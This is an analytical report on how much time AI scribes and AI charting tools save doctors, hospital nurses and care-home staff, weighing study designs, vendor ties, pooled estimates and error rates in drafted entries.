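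The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among colleagues without a scribe from the change among adopters over the same period. In the unadjusted averages, adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight scheduled hours, while their colleagues' rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours. Each change was about seven minutes, so roughly half of the unadjusted gap comes from the increase in colleagues' documentation time.

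That is valid if the adopters' documentation would also have grown without the scribe. But at four of the five systems clinicians opted in, and those who volunteered may have differed from those who didn't. They may have been enthusiasts who were already getting faster with the software, or they may have volunteered when their notes were unusually burdensome and would have eased anyway. Either would make the estimate too high. The researchers checked whether the two groups had followed parallel trends before adoption and found no detectable difference for most of the earlier months. This supports the comparison but can't rule out a change that began when clinicians volunteered.

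Mass General Brigham supplied 5,007 of the 6,772 clinicians in the comparison group, but excluding them did not weaken the result. Some of the researchers have ties to scribe companies. Rotenstein sits on an advisory board at Augmedix, a medical documentation firm, and another author advises Abridge unpaid on behalf of Yale. Mass General Brigham also held an investment in Abridge during the study. A grant from a Wisconsin health endowment paid for much of the work, and no vendor is listed as a funder. The savings are modest, so these ties don't seem to have inflated them.

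The table shows the adjusted change in minutes per eight scheduled patient hours for each group of adopters compared with non-adopters. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Group (number with a scribe) | Documentation | Total EHR time | Outside scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending physicians (1,574) | −13.3 | −8.2 | +0.2 n.s. |
| Advanced practice clinicians (198) | −27.6 | −39.3 | −19.7 |
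| Resident physicians (37) | −94.4 | −113.9 | −89.9 |
| Primary care (509) | −26.9 | −25.0 | −3.4 n.s. |
| Medical specialties (1,080) | −12.5 | −9.9 | −2.6 n.s. |
| Surgical specialties (220) | −7.0 | −2.8 n.s. | −5.1 n.s. |
| Scribe in half of visits or more (577) | −27.3 | −21.3 | −5.5 n.s. |
| Less use, or use unknown (1,232) | −9.8 | −9.1 | −1.9 n.s. |

Advanced practice clinicians saved about twice as much documentation time as attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors. Before adoption, they spent 3.25 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 2.52 for attendings. Their saving was also larger as a share of that time, at 14% compared with 9%. The study does not separate nurse practitioners from physician assistants, so the time saved by nurse practitioners alone is unknown.

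Their other two gains, in total EHR time and after-hours work, are much less certain. Total EHR time fell by 12 minutes more than documentation time did, which is odd for a tool that writes notes. The plain averages also show smaller differences. After-hours work fell by 0.04 hours, a little over two minutes, among advanced practice clinicians both with and without a scribe. Their total EHR time fell by 0.34 hours with a scribe and 0.19 without, a gap of nine minutes. The same calculation for attending physicians gives a gap of 11 minutes.

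These averages are crude. They ignore differences in the number of visits, and their "after" period starts when the first clinician at each institution got a scribe, so it includes months when many adopters were still waiting for theirs. That would make the gain look smaller for everybody, but it would not explain why the advantage over attending physicians disappears, unless advanced practice clinicians tended to get their scribes later. The advantage in documentation does appear in the plain averages (11 minutes against six). It is therefore reasonable to believe that scribes cut note-writing more for advanced practice clinicians than for doctors, but to doubt that they cut evening work by 20 minutes.

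The figures for resident physicians are too unreliable to use. The adjusted estimate is a saving of nearly two hours, but in the unadjusted averages total EHR time fell by 1.71 hours among the 37 residents with a scribe and by 1.92 hours among the 633 without. Residents get quicker as they train. The model adjusts for month-to-month trends across all clinicians, so the estimated saving may include improvement that residents would have made without a scribe.

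Heavier users saved more time, which has led to calls for more training. Rotenstein and colleagues write that only about 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, repeats the figure as a share of users. That figure is 577 of all 1,809 adopters, but the researchers had no usage data for 452 of them because some vendors could not supply it. Among the 1,357 adopters with usage data, the share is 43%.

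The same 452 people affect the comparison between heavy and light users. The study groups them with the 780 clinicians known to have used the scribe in fewer than half of visits, for a total of 1,232 in the last row of the table. If some of the 452 were heavy users, the saving for light users is smaller than 9.8 minutes. Neither figure proves that getting light users to use the scribe more would save more time. Some clinicians may use it constantly because it suits their patients and their way of talking, and others may have been right to stop using it.

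All these estimates cover only the early months of use. The UCLA trial lasted two months and the Wisconsin trial 24 weeks. Rotenstein and colleagues consider their results most reliable for up to five months after adoption. Savings might grow as clinicians learn which visits suit the scribe and as the products improve, or shrink if clinicians return to old habits or the notes get longer.

### Emergency departments

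Emergency medicine is a harder setting for a scribe because doctors see several patients at once, interruptions are constant, and some patients can't speak. The emergency studies covered here are also weaker, since none assigned the scribe at random.

At Stanford, Preiksaitis and colleagues examined 10,344 visits handled by 100 attending physicians between February 2025 and March 2026. The doctors used the scribe in 18.2% of them. The researchers defined documentation time as EHR activity that contributes to writing the note during the scheduled shift. It was 72.6 seconds shorter per visit with the scribe, after adjusting for the patient's age, urgency, number of diagnoses and area of the department. That is a cut of about 28%, close to the 32% per scribed visit that the UCLA result would imply. With the scribe, documentation after the end of the shift rose by 9.1 seconds per visit, and total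 EHR time fell by 56.6 seconds.

The paper converts the main result to a saving of 24 minutes per eight-hour shift, assuming that a doctor sees 20 patients and uses the scribe for all of them. At the rate of use observed in the study, a doctor would use it for between three and four of the 20 and save a little over four minutes. For total EHR time, the saving is 19 minutes if the scribe is used for every patient and just over three at the observed rate. The real savings are probably smaller, because the times come from Epic's log, whose five-second cut-off misses most silent reading of the draft.

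Even the 72.6 seconds may not be due to the scribe, because doctors chose which patients to record. Patients with a scribed visit were younger and less urgent on average, and 30% of them were seen by video, against 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for these differences and then looked for signs of further selection. If doctors had saved the scribe for simple cases, they should also have spent less time on those patients' test orders and on messages, and for the most part they did not. This is fairly good evidence that selection doesn't explain all of the time saved.

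A second check shows that the result was not a fluke of the statistical model, but it doesn't establish whether the effect came from the scribe or from doctors using it with easier patients. The researchers shuffled the "scribe used" label at random among each doctor's own visits, 200 times, and the effect disappeared. It would have disappeared in either case, because shuffling breaks the label's link to easy patients as well as its link to the scribe.

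A study at Inova, a hospital group in Virginia, seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 14 emergency departments where clinicians used Abridge for 8.6% of 315,242 notes. They compared each clinician's AI notes with the same clinician's ordinary notes and found no difference in editing time. The median was about 19 minutes for AI notes and 18 for ordinary ones, and the typical clinician's two times differed by ten seconds.

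The reason is that editing time starts after the first draft exists, so it leaves out the typing or dictation of that draft, which for an ordinary note is the work a scribe takes over. The result therefore shows that editing an AI draft takes as long as editing one's own, but it doesn't measure the time saved by not having to write the draft. Clinicians did type 722 fewer characters in each AI note. Typing those would take almost three minutes at an ordinary speed of 52 words a minute, although many clinicians would have dictated instead.

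Inova's clinicians also finished AI notes earlier, by 3.4 hours for patients they admitted and 6.0 hours for those they sent home. These figures measure when notes were finished, not how long they took to write. A note finished earlier may take just as long to write, but the next team can read it sooner and the doctor no longer has to think about it. Even this result is uncertain. When the researchers compared changes over time between users and non-users, the difference favoured non-users by five hours and was not statistically significant. That comparison was unlikely to be reliable, because the "before" figure for AI users came from two or three clinicians in a pilot.

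The scribe also added some wasted work, since about a quarter of the 17,780 recordings that clinicians started produced no note. The study gives no reason, and none of its time measures includes the minutes spent on those recordings.

Use grew later. By early 2026, 202 of 414 Inova emergency clinicians were active users, and 77% of those wrote more than 40% of their notes with the scribe. At one point the paper gives this as 77% of all the emergency clinicians, but the correct share is about 38%. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that low early use is partly a matter of habit, but also has causes that won't go away with time, including resuscitations, patients who can't communicate, broken-up or multilingual conversations, and visits so short that a template is quicker.

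In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, nine of 40 consultants and 11 of 23 trainees accepted the offer of a scribe. The study estimated the time saved without timing anybody. It calculated that typing the 54,140 words in the final notes at 52 words a minute would take about 17 hours, and compared this with the time for the software to generate drafts and for doctors to read them. This assumes that doctors without a scribe would have typed notes just as long, but a busy emergency doctor might well have written half as much.

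Some of these doctors could have had a human scribe instead, a person who sits in on the visit and writes the note. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a human scribe programme at two academic emergency departments that cut documentation time by 36%. Stanford's study excluded visits with human scribes, so it measured the time saved compared with doctors who write their own notes. A hospital that replaces human scribes with software may save a lot of money without saving doctors any time.

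### Why two pooled estimates disagree

Two recent reviews combined studies of documentation time and reached very different estimates. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a standardised mean difference of −0.72 (−0.99 to −0.45). *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reports −0.24 (−1.10 to 0.61), which is not statistically significant. A standardised mean difference is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, and it lets reviewers combine studies that used different units. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 to 0.5 is small and 0.5 to 0.8 is moderate.

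The reviews pooled different studies. Zhao and colleagues included 17 in which clinicians edited the AI's draft, and classed none as a randomised trial. Four used invented or simulated cases. The pool mixes scribes with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and one study was about replies to patients' messages, where AI saved no time. The studies also used different measures of time, including consultation length and after-hours work. Differences between studies, rather than chance, account for 93% of the variation in results, so the average does not describe any particular tool or clinic. Small studies with large effects were also over-represented, which usually means that some small studies with disappointing results were not published.

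Gong and colleagues focused mainly on mental workload and accepted only studies that used an established workload or burnout questionnaire, which excluded much of the research on time. Their pooled result for documentation time comes from just two studies, with 137 people in total and no control groups. One of these studies tested Abridge's scribe at Sutter Health, an investor in Abridge, and recruited champions of the tool. The review also covers the UCLA and Wisconsin trials, but the pooled result does not include their time results.

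The interval is wide mostly because of the statistical method. Gong and colleagues used a cautious formula that makes the interval about 6.5 times wider when there are only two studies. With the conventional formula, the same data give an interval from −0.37 to −0.11, which would count as a significant saving. The cautious interval also contains −0.72, so the two reviews don't contradict each other. The second review's two small studies are too little evidence to conclude that scribes save no time.

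The lack of control groups is a problem for both. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, another review, describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. A before-and-after study would have reported a saving of half a minute, but non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the scribe can account for about 12 seconds. But a comparison group is not enough by itself. In Zhao and colleagues' pool, the studies with one gave the same average effect as the studies without, possibly because enthusiasts had volunteered for both.

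*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026), a review led by staff at Houston Methodist, gives −0.72 standard deviations as its main figure for the time scribes save outside emergency departments. That figure is implausible as a guide to ordinary clinics. Among the scribe users in Rotenstein and colleagues' study, documentation time before adoption had a standard deviation of 1.76 hours per eight scheduled hours, so a saving of 0.72 standard deviations would be 76 minutes, nearly half of their documentation time. They actually saved 16 minutes, or 0.15 standard deviations.

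## Does AI charting save hospital nurses time?

AI charting reached hospital wards later than AI scribes reached clinics. Baptist Health in Jacksonville, Florida, one of the first hospital groups to use it, started in August 2024, according to Nursing Catalyst's *Reclaiming Time at the Bedside*, a series of reports for nursing executives. Savings published since then range from 8 to 45 minutes per 12-hour shift. The figures come from hospitals that use the software or companies that sell it, and the largest applies only to the nurses who used it most.

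### How a spoken finding becomes an entry

AI charting for nurses has to put each finding in the right flowsheet row, in a form that the row accepts, whereas a finding in a doctor's note can go almost anywhere and still make sense. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) draws on flowsheets from three hospitals and describes tables with hundreds to thousands of rows. Each hospital has its own table, so a system that matches speech to rows at one hospital needs new work at the next. All the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI charting software.

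Nurses at Mercy, a 55-hospital group based in St. Louis, use Microsoft's Dragon Copilot. A nurse might start her morning assessment by opening Rover, a phone app from the electronic health record vendor Epic, and recording herself as she examines the patient. She might say "pulses are palpable", meaning she can feel them. Speech recognition software then transcribes the recording.

In the system that Corbeil and colleagues built, a language model cuts the transcript into segments, separating a remark about pulses from one about breathing. The whole flowsheet is too long for most models to process at once, so a search keeps only the rows closest in meaning to each segment. For pulses, these would probably be the rows for the wrists, groin and feet on both sides. The model extracts what the nurse reported and converts it into a value that the row allows. Draft entries appear in Rover for the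 nurse to review and file to the record, a sequence that the American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* also describes.

In *Ambient AI for Nurses* (Wicklund, 2025), Cheryl Denison, a nurse who works on Mercy's clinical software, explains that when a nurse says "pulses are palpable" without specifying which ones, the software fills in all of them. A nurse who checked only the feet gets draft entries for the wrists and groin as well. If she files them, the record contains findings that nobody made. Mercy encourages nurses to say "pedal pulses", the medical term for pulses in the feet. That works, but only because they have learned how the software interprets their words.

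Corbeil and colleagues found two common causes of error. Sometimes the nurse left out an identifier and the model had to infer it, and sometimes the model had to choose the right point on a medical scale from a description. They tested 149 dictations, each with about 12 findings, and the best model reached an average F1 score of 92.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of drafted entries that are correct with the share of true findings that the software captured. At that level, a nurse can expect roughly one wrong entry and one missing entry per dictation, though a finding in the wrong row counts as both.

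Longer dictations seem to be harder. *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026) used invented nurse dictations, more than twice as long as the hospital ones, and a table of 193 fields. Its best set-up, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 80.4. About 21% of its entries were wrong, and it missed or misrecorded about 18% of the findings. In a typical dictation, that is two or three wrong entries and two or three missed or misrecorded findings. Newer models may do better, but real flowsheets often have far more than 193 rows. Some of the measured error is disagreement about how to chart. Two expert annotators who labelled the same sample of invented dictations for Corbeil and colleagues agreed only 86.8% of the time.

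Charting software can flag a missing detail instead of guessing. SingHealth, a hospital group in Singapore, adapted its in-house scribe for senior nurses who write up safety incidents. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, written by the tool's developers, describes a draft that visibly marks any missing safety-critical element for the nurse to complete. The same design in a flowsheet would leave the pulse rows blank and prompt the nurse to specify which ones she meant. She would spend a few seconds answering but would not have to spot a false entry among dozens of true ones. The study examined the quality of the reports, not the time they took.

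### Speaking findings aloud on a busy ward

Denison told Wicklund that nurses usually keep their assessments in their heads. At Reid Health in Indiana, which uses a tool made by Abridge, nurses told patients some findings during exams, but not in the detail the software needed. Reid Health's chief nursing officer told MedCity News (2026) that changing this habit took a lot of work. Baptist Health set up practice labs in break rooms and empty patient rooms, where nurses rehearsed speaking their assessments. Atrium Health Union, a hospital in North Carolina, won a $100,000 award to train its nurses with virtual reality (Bruce, 2025, *Atrium Health gets $100K to train nurses on ambient AI*).

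Narration is part of the work of recording care, so the time it takes reduces the net saving. If examining a patient takes a nurse four minutes in silence and six with narration, the tool must save more than two minutes of typing for the nurse to gain time. The extra talk may still be worthwhile. Denison says that Mercy's patients like it because they feel their nurses are talking to them more, and a patient who hears the findings is better informed.

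Short commands avoid much of the narration. With Aiva Health's app, a nurse presses a button and speaks one remark. Sarah Visker, who works for Aiva, gives an example in *What 2 Million Flowsheet Rows Tell Us About Ambient Documentation for Nurses* (Visker, 2026). A single remark covers at least six entries: the pain score, where the pain is, what it feels like, the warm compress the nurse applied, how much lunch the patient ate and how much urine she passed. Visker writes that staff mostly use voice to chart frequent tasks done away from a computer, such as hourly safety checks and fluid records.

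Aiva's total of two million rows, which covers several hospital groups, is less than it sounds. At the pace Collins and colleagues counted, nurses make that many entries by hand in about 2,300 to 3,200 shifts. Visker gives no figures for time.

Interruptions are harder to design around. Nishida, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Barriers to Hands-Free, Eyes-Free Voice Input for Nursing Records*, tested voice notes in a catheter insertion room at Kyoto University Hospital. They chose this room because it should have been an easy setting, with one patient at a time and work that follows a fixed order. Five nurses wore an earphone and dictated events to Google Assistant during eight procedures while also keeping the usual handwritten record.

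Before and during the procedures, the nurses captured 40 to 100% of events by voice. Afterwards, when they had to look after the patient, speak to the ward and finish the record within a few minutes, they captured 0 to 12%. Across all eight cases, the voice record had 88 entries and the paper record had 166. Nurses were also embarrassed to speak loudly enough to activate the device, and often stepped away from the patient to do it, which defeated the purpose of charting at the bedside.

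This was a small test of a consumer voice assistant in the winter of 2022–23, before hospitals had AI charting. Each note took 10 to 15 seconds of back-and-forth, which current tools avoid, and the researchers had told the nurses to put the paper record first. But better speech recognition would not remove the embarrassment or give a nurse time to speak when several people need her at once.

Hospitals that help build these tools take on extra work. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago developed one with a technology company and several other health systems. A manager there described unprecedented legal and compliance questions, vague timelines and a product that changed during the rollout, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders.

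### The Bon Secours Mercy study

The most useful figure for hospital nurses comes from Bon Secours Mercy Health, a Cincinnati group separate from Mercy in St. Louis. Brian Weirich, LeAnn Martin and Allison Corbin published it in *Nurse Leader* in April 2026. According to HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing*, AI charting saved 20.6 minutes per nurse in a 12-hour shift, with an average of 4.5 patients each. That is about 4.6 minutes per patient and just under 3% of the shift. The study covered charting for daily safety and care checks, fluid balance, vital signs and the head-to-toe assessment.

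HealthExec does not report what the 20.6-minute figure was compared with or how it was measured. The comparison could be with the same nurses before the rollout, nurses on other wards, or an estimate of how long manual charting takes. If the figure came from an EHR log, the net saving would be smaller, because logs miss the time nurses spend narrating and often the time they spend reading silently. If an observer timed the whole task, the figure could be close to the net saving.

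Even at face value, a saving of 20.6 minutes is not much more than the 18 minutes per shift that UCHealth reported saving without AI, by deleting unnecessary flowsheet fields. Neither figure comes from a controlled trial, and the two hospitals may have started with very different flowsheets, so the comparison does not show which method works better. But a hospital that buys AI charting before trimming its flowsheet pays for software to fill in rows that nobody needs, and for nurses to check them.

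Weirich and colleagues also estimate that the average saving across the whole hospital group would be 36.3 minutes if the rest of its nurses matched what those in the leading units already achieve. This figure is an extrapolation, not a measured result. They argue that differences in leadership and adoption, rather than limits of the product, explain the gap between the leading units and the others.

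That may be partly true, but the best results in any group of units are partly luck, and the leading units may also have patients whose charting suits the tool. The best result was a 94% reduction in daily safety and care checks, presumably in the time spent charting them. These checks are repetitive and often have the same answers, so one spoken sentence can fill in many rows, as one click on a macro can. Units with sicker patients have more charting that doesn't fit this pattern, however well they are managed.

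Bon Secours Mercy made the tool compulsory and expected nurses to use it in every patient interaction. Weirich and colleagues write that adoption improved when managers made this clear and backed it with training and coaching. Because use was compulsory, the average should include nurses who disliked the tool, which makes it more informative than an average from volunteers. However, HealthExec doesn't report the hours spent on training and coaching, so the net saving is harder to judge. Some in the profession want nurses to have more say over such decisions. Hagland (2026) interviewed one of them, Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, the parent body of the American Nurses Association, in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*.

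Weirich, the lead author, is now chief nursing officer at Microsoft, which benefits if hospitals believe in this kind of software. That is a reason for caution, even though the product tested may not have been Microsoft's. THMA's *Inside Abridge's Ambient Nursing Documentation Pilots* links Bon Secours Mercy to Abridge, a competitor. The researchers were also assessing a project that their own organisation had chosen and led.

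### What other hospitals have published

The table grades what seven hospital groups have made public about nurses. A "vendor claim" is a figure from the company selling the tool, and a "pilot figure" is one from the hospital with no stated comparison.

| Hospital group | Result for nurses | Share of a 12-hour shift | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bon Secours Mercy | 20.6 minutes saved | 2.9% | Study by its own leaders |
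| Mercy | 8–24 minutes saved by high-use nurses | 1.1–3.3% | Vendor claim |
| Reid Health | 30–45 minutes saved by high-use nurses | 4.2–6.3% | Pilot figure |
| Tampa General | Flowsheet time down 13% and 9% | Not given | Pilot figure |
| Baptist Health | No time figure | – | Pilot under way |
| Cedars-Sinai | No time figure | – | Pilot under way |
| Jefferson Health | A target, no time figure | – | Pilot under way |

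The figures in Mercy (2025), which Microsoft supplied, also include a 29% cut in "incremental overtime" and a 21% cut in documentation latency, the delay between an observation and its entry in the record. Lower latency helps the next person who reads the chart, but a nurse can enter something sooner without spending less time on it. Less overtime is closer to what nurses want. Denison describes the overtime Mercy tracks as mostly time spent adding data to the flowsheet at the end of a shift, so a real cut would mean that nurses went home earlier. The percentage alone doesn't show how much earlier. If the average nurse stayed ten minutes late, a 29% cut would save about three minutes.

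The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) cites one Mercy nurse who said the tool saved her about two hours of charting in a 12-hour shift. That is five times the top of Microsoft's own range and nearly all of the 132 minutes that Donna Wellbaum of UCLA Health gave as a nurse's total documentation time. The Mercy nurse may have had a lot of charting that day, or may have overestimated the saving. The association was about to host a webinar with Microsoft when it published the article.

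Reid Health's figure is higher than Microsoft's, but it comes from an executive's remark to MedCity News and covers only heavy users, who may have had the most to gain. The executive said the time went to patient care or to getting home on time, but not how much went to each. Reid's vacancy rate for registered nurses also fell from 18% to 8% after the rollout. However, the hospital was hiring more new graduates than at any time in her 18 years there, and the figures don't separate the tool's effect from that of recruitment.

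When Tampa General, a teaching hospital in Florida, announced its tool, its chief nursing executive said Microsoft's technology could give nurses back "hours of time per shift", Daily Nurse reported. The pilot covered 41 staff on one neurological ward, according to Nursing Catalyst. If those nurses charted for the 132 minutes that Wellbaum gives, reductions of 13% and 9% would save 17 and 12 minutes. The hospital also reports 24,000 fewer clicks. At one second per click, that is under seven hours, or about ten minutes in total for each member of staff.

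Baptist's leaders acknowledge that their ability to measure outcomes is limited so far. Their second phase would also make any time saving hard to interpret. In July 2025 they made the tool compulsory on one high-performing ward, and for 60 days they gave its nurses fewer patients, round-the-clock technical support and on-site help from Microsoft staff. Nurses with fewer patients chart less with or without AI, so a fair comparison would have to start after normal assignments resumed. Reducing the load was a sensible way to teach a new skill, but the extra staffing is part of the project's cost.

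Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles began testing Aiva's app on a 48-bed surgical unit. Neither the American Hospital Association's account, which covers only the start of the test, nor Visker's article, which comes from the supplier, includes data on time.

Jefferson Health, which has 33 hospital campuses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, wants to return 10 million hours to its clinicians by 2028. As part of the plan, it is piloting AI charting on nursing units, according to *Can ambient AI work for nurses?* (2026), a Becker's article copied on the Awesome Capital blog. If nurses saved 20.6 minutes per shift, as at Bon Secours Mercy, it would take 29 million shifts to save 10 million hours, a year's work for about 190,000 full-time nurses. Nurses' charting can therefore supply only a small part of the target.

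Jefferson's published results are for doctors and advanced practice clinicians, who finished charts up to 39% faster (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*). Advanced practice clinicians saved 2.5 times as much time per day as doctors, a difference in the same direction as the one Rotenstein and colleagues found. These results are a poor guide to how much time ward nurses can expect to save.

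### Studies of spoken nursing records

Academic research on nurses is thinner than the research on doctors, and its results are mixed. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, a paper by German care-home researchers, summarises the earlier work. In one review, many studies found shorter documentation time, but a substantial number found no significant effect. In a test with set scenarios, voice recognition saved up to 6.1 minutes per scenario compared with a keyboard. A hospital time-and-motion study found that nurses using a mobile bedside app spent less time in the record and more time with patients. Hospitals want that extra time with patients, but it came from letting nurses chart at the bedside, which doesn't necessarily require AI.

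A larger project in Taiwan has the opposite weakness, with plenty of use but no measurement of time. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for China Medical University Hospital in Taichung, where nurses mix Mandarin with English medical terms. Off-the-shelf speech recognition had a 44.8% error rate on their speech, and training it on recordings from the hospital's nurses cut this to 6.7%. GPT-4o then sorts the transcript into a nursing note with headings for data, action, response and teaching. This is easier than filling in a flowsheet with hundreds of rows.

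Nurses made 65,417 notes with the system in August 2025, about twice the 32,724 they made in March. Use was voluntary, and people rarely keep choosing a tool that slows them down, so the increase is some evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't measure time saved. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the system reduced the burden of manual documentation. According to the abstract, 91 of 120 nurses reported less work and more complete records, but in the results section the 91 are reported only as having had a favourable experience. The 120 were volunteers, about 12% of the nurses on the participating units.

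The accuracy results are also easy to overstate. The system's F1 score of 0.82 measures whether text appeared under the right headings, not whether the content was correct. A separate test found that 8% of notes contained at least one statement the nurse had not made, but GPT-4o both wrote and judged the notes. At August's volume, 8% would be about 5,200 notes a month for nurses to catch before filing.

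A tool can also fail to save time because staff say too little to it. *Effects of Introducing Generative AI in Rehabilitation Clinical Documentation* compared two periods, one with an AI tool that turns voice memos into records. Staff averaged 305 seconds per record in one period and 336 in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers found that voice memos with little detail produced incomplete drafts, and that completing them took up the time the tool might have saved. The study covered rehabilitation staff, but ward nurses who chart silently face the same problem. Studies like these are a poor substitute for a trial that assigns the tool at random, such as a stepped-wedge trial among nurses in Wisconsin.

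### Handover summaries

Before a shift ends, nurses prepare a summary of each patient for the colleague who takes over. Much of this work is collecting information already in the record, so software can draft the summary without anyone speaking. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at three hospitals of Taipei Medical University. When a nurse selects a patient, the software gathers recent vital signs, test results, scans, wound records and other data from up to nine systems. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro turns the data into a draft, which the nurse edits and confirms.

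The researchers used the software's logs to time each document from the click that opened it to the click that confirmed it. This includes the wait for the draft and the nurse's review, so it is a better measure than time spent typing. Before the change, a document took about four minutes per patient. Afterwards it took 63 seconds less (95% confidence interval 54 to 73). Nurses said they prepared five to seven handovers per shift, so each nurse saved between five and seven and a half minutes per shift. They also estimated that the whole handover took about an hour, including the conversation explaining the patients to the next nurse, which the software does not shorten.

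This is the most convincing time result for hospital nurses, because it rests on more than 400,000 documents and a clear definition. However, the "before" period was a single month, September 2024, and there was no control group. The team also reorganised the handover form when it introduced the AI. Some of the saving probably came from having the data on one screen, which ordinary software could have provided. The old form let nurses save a half-finished draft and come back to it, so the earlier times may include interruptions, though the researchers excluded any document that took more than 20 minutes.

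Chen and colleagues' estimate of the total saving, roughly 470 to 980 hours a month, seems too low. They multiplied the saving per document by the number of patients admitted each month, but each patient needs a new document on every shift. The hospitals produced about 107,000 documents in October 2024, and at 63 seconds each the saving is closer to 1,900 hours. That is about an hour a month for each of the roughly 1,850 nurses across the three hospitals.

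The division of the remaining time between the AI and the nurse is less reliable. Review time is about 6.7 times the AI's drafting time at every hospital, on every shift and in every month. A measured ratio would vary more, so the split looks like the result of a formula. Nurses edited between 51 and 86% of drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The logs can't show whether they left the rest unchanged because the drafts were right or because they hadn't read them.

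Vendors now sell summaries to ward nurses in other countries too. Ambience Healthcare launched summaries together with flowsheet charting in June 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Ambience Healthcare Unveils AI-Native Inpatient Nursing Suite to Reduce Cognitive Burden*). Critics expect such products to give nurses a different kind of desk work. *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Wells and Park, 2026), describes a nurse called Susan who spends part of her night looking for errors in AI charting summaries. Susan is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the complaint but doesn't show how common it is.

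Surgeons at Children's Health in Dallas use an AI tool that condenses their notes for the nurses who receive a child in intensive care after an operation. A nursing team there compared the quality of AI and surgeon-written versions in a review of 117 summaries and presented the results at a conference in October 2026. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that the AI versions did better on seven of nine qualities, including thoroughness, usefulness and clarity.

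The two exceptions were accuracy and being up to date. After surgery, these matter more than good organisation, because a clear summary with an old drug dose is more dangerous than a cramped one with the right dose. The AI versions spelled out the surgeons' abbreviations in plain English, but they took longer to read, and some passages made nurses stop and wonder whether the surgeon had meant what the text said. The team did not report times. If a nurse has to ring the surgeon to check a passage, both lose a few minutes during one of the busiest parts of the child's stay.

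## Does AI documentation save time in care homes, home care and social work?

Care homes have better evidence on AI charting than hospitals do, because observers in Germany followed nurses through whole shifts before and after their homes introduced it. British social workers have taken up AI quickly, but their councils have mostly measured time savings by asking staff. There is very little measurement for care assistants and home carers.

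### Fifteen minutes a shift in German care homes

The German homes used voize, an AI charting app for smartphones from a Berlin company of the same name. The nurse dictates, and the app drafts entries that the nurse reviews and approves before they go into the home's record.

For *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, observers followed 52 registered nurses in 14 homes for one morning shift each before they began using the app. They followed 44 of them for another morning shift about eight weeks after the app's introduction, for a total of about 770 hours of observation. They timed each documentation task, counting writing on a computer, on paper or in the app, looking up information, reviewing entries, jotting down notes, getting to a computer and logging in.

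Documentation time fell from 53.9 to 39.1 minutes per shift. After adjustment for the nurses' age, gender and how they had documented before, the reduction was 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 8 to 22), or 28%. That is about 3% of an eight-hour shift, similar to the share Bon Secours Mercy reported for its hospital nurses.

The table breaks down the change in average minutes per shift. The "after" figures include statistical estimates for the eight nurses who dropped out.

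| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing entries | 44.2 | 31.0 | −13.3 |
| Jotting down notes | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Looking up information | 3.5 | 4.8 | +1.3 |
| Reviewing entries | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| Logging in to a computer | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Walking to a computer | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Waiting for a computer | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | 53.9 | 39.1 | −14.8 |

Walking, waiting and logging in took just over two minutes to begin with, so avoiding them saved only about one minute. The phone probably also explains the fall in jotted notes, since nurses who can chart in the corridor have less reason to write things down and copy them out later. A charting app without AI might have saved the same time, but the study didn't include one for comparison.

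Nurses spent slightly more time reviewing entries and looking things up. A minute and a half of reviewing per shift seems very short for nurses who must approve every draft, and the observers may have timed some of the reviewing as writing in the app. That would not change the total, which includes both tasks.

At baseline, the nurses spent 54 minutes on documentation, about 11% of an eight-hour shift. The researchers had assumed 160 minutes, or a third of the shift, and expected a saving of 23 minutes, based on a survey of 55 nurses who already used voize. The actual saving was smaller in minutes but much larger as a percentage. Applying the 28% to the assumed 160 minutes would give a saving of 45 minutes, three times what the observers recorded. The observers covered only morning shifts. Nurses may document more at other times of day, but nobody has shown that the percentage saved would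 stay the same.

The nurses estimated that the app cut their documentation time from 67 minutes to 36, a saving of 31 minutes and about twice what the observers recorded. Most of the discrepancy comes from the estimate for before the app, which was 13 minutes above the observers' figure. The estimate for after it was three minutes below theirs. The nurses may have remembered the old way of working as slower than it was, or counted tasks that the observers left out.

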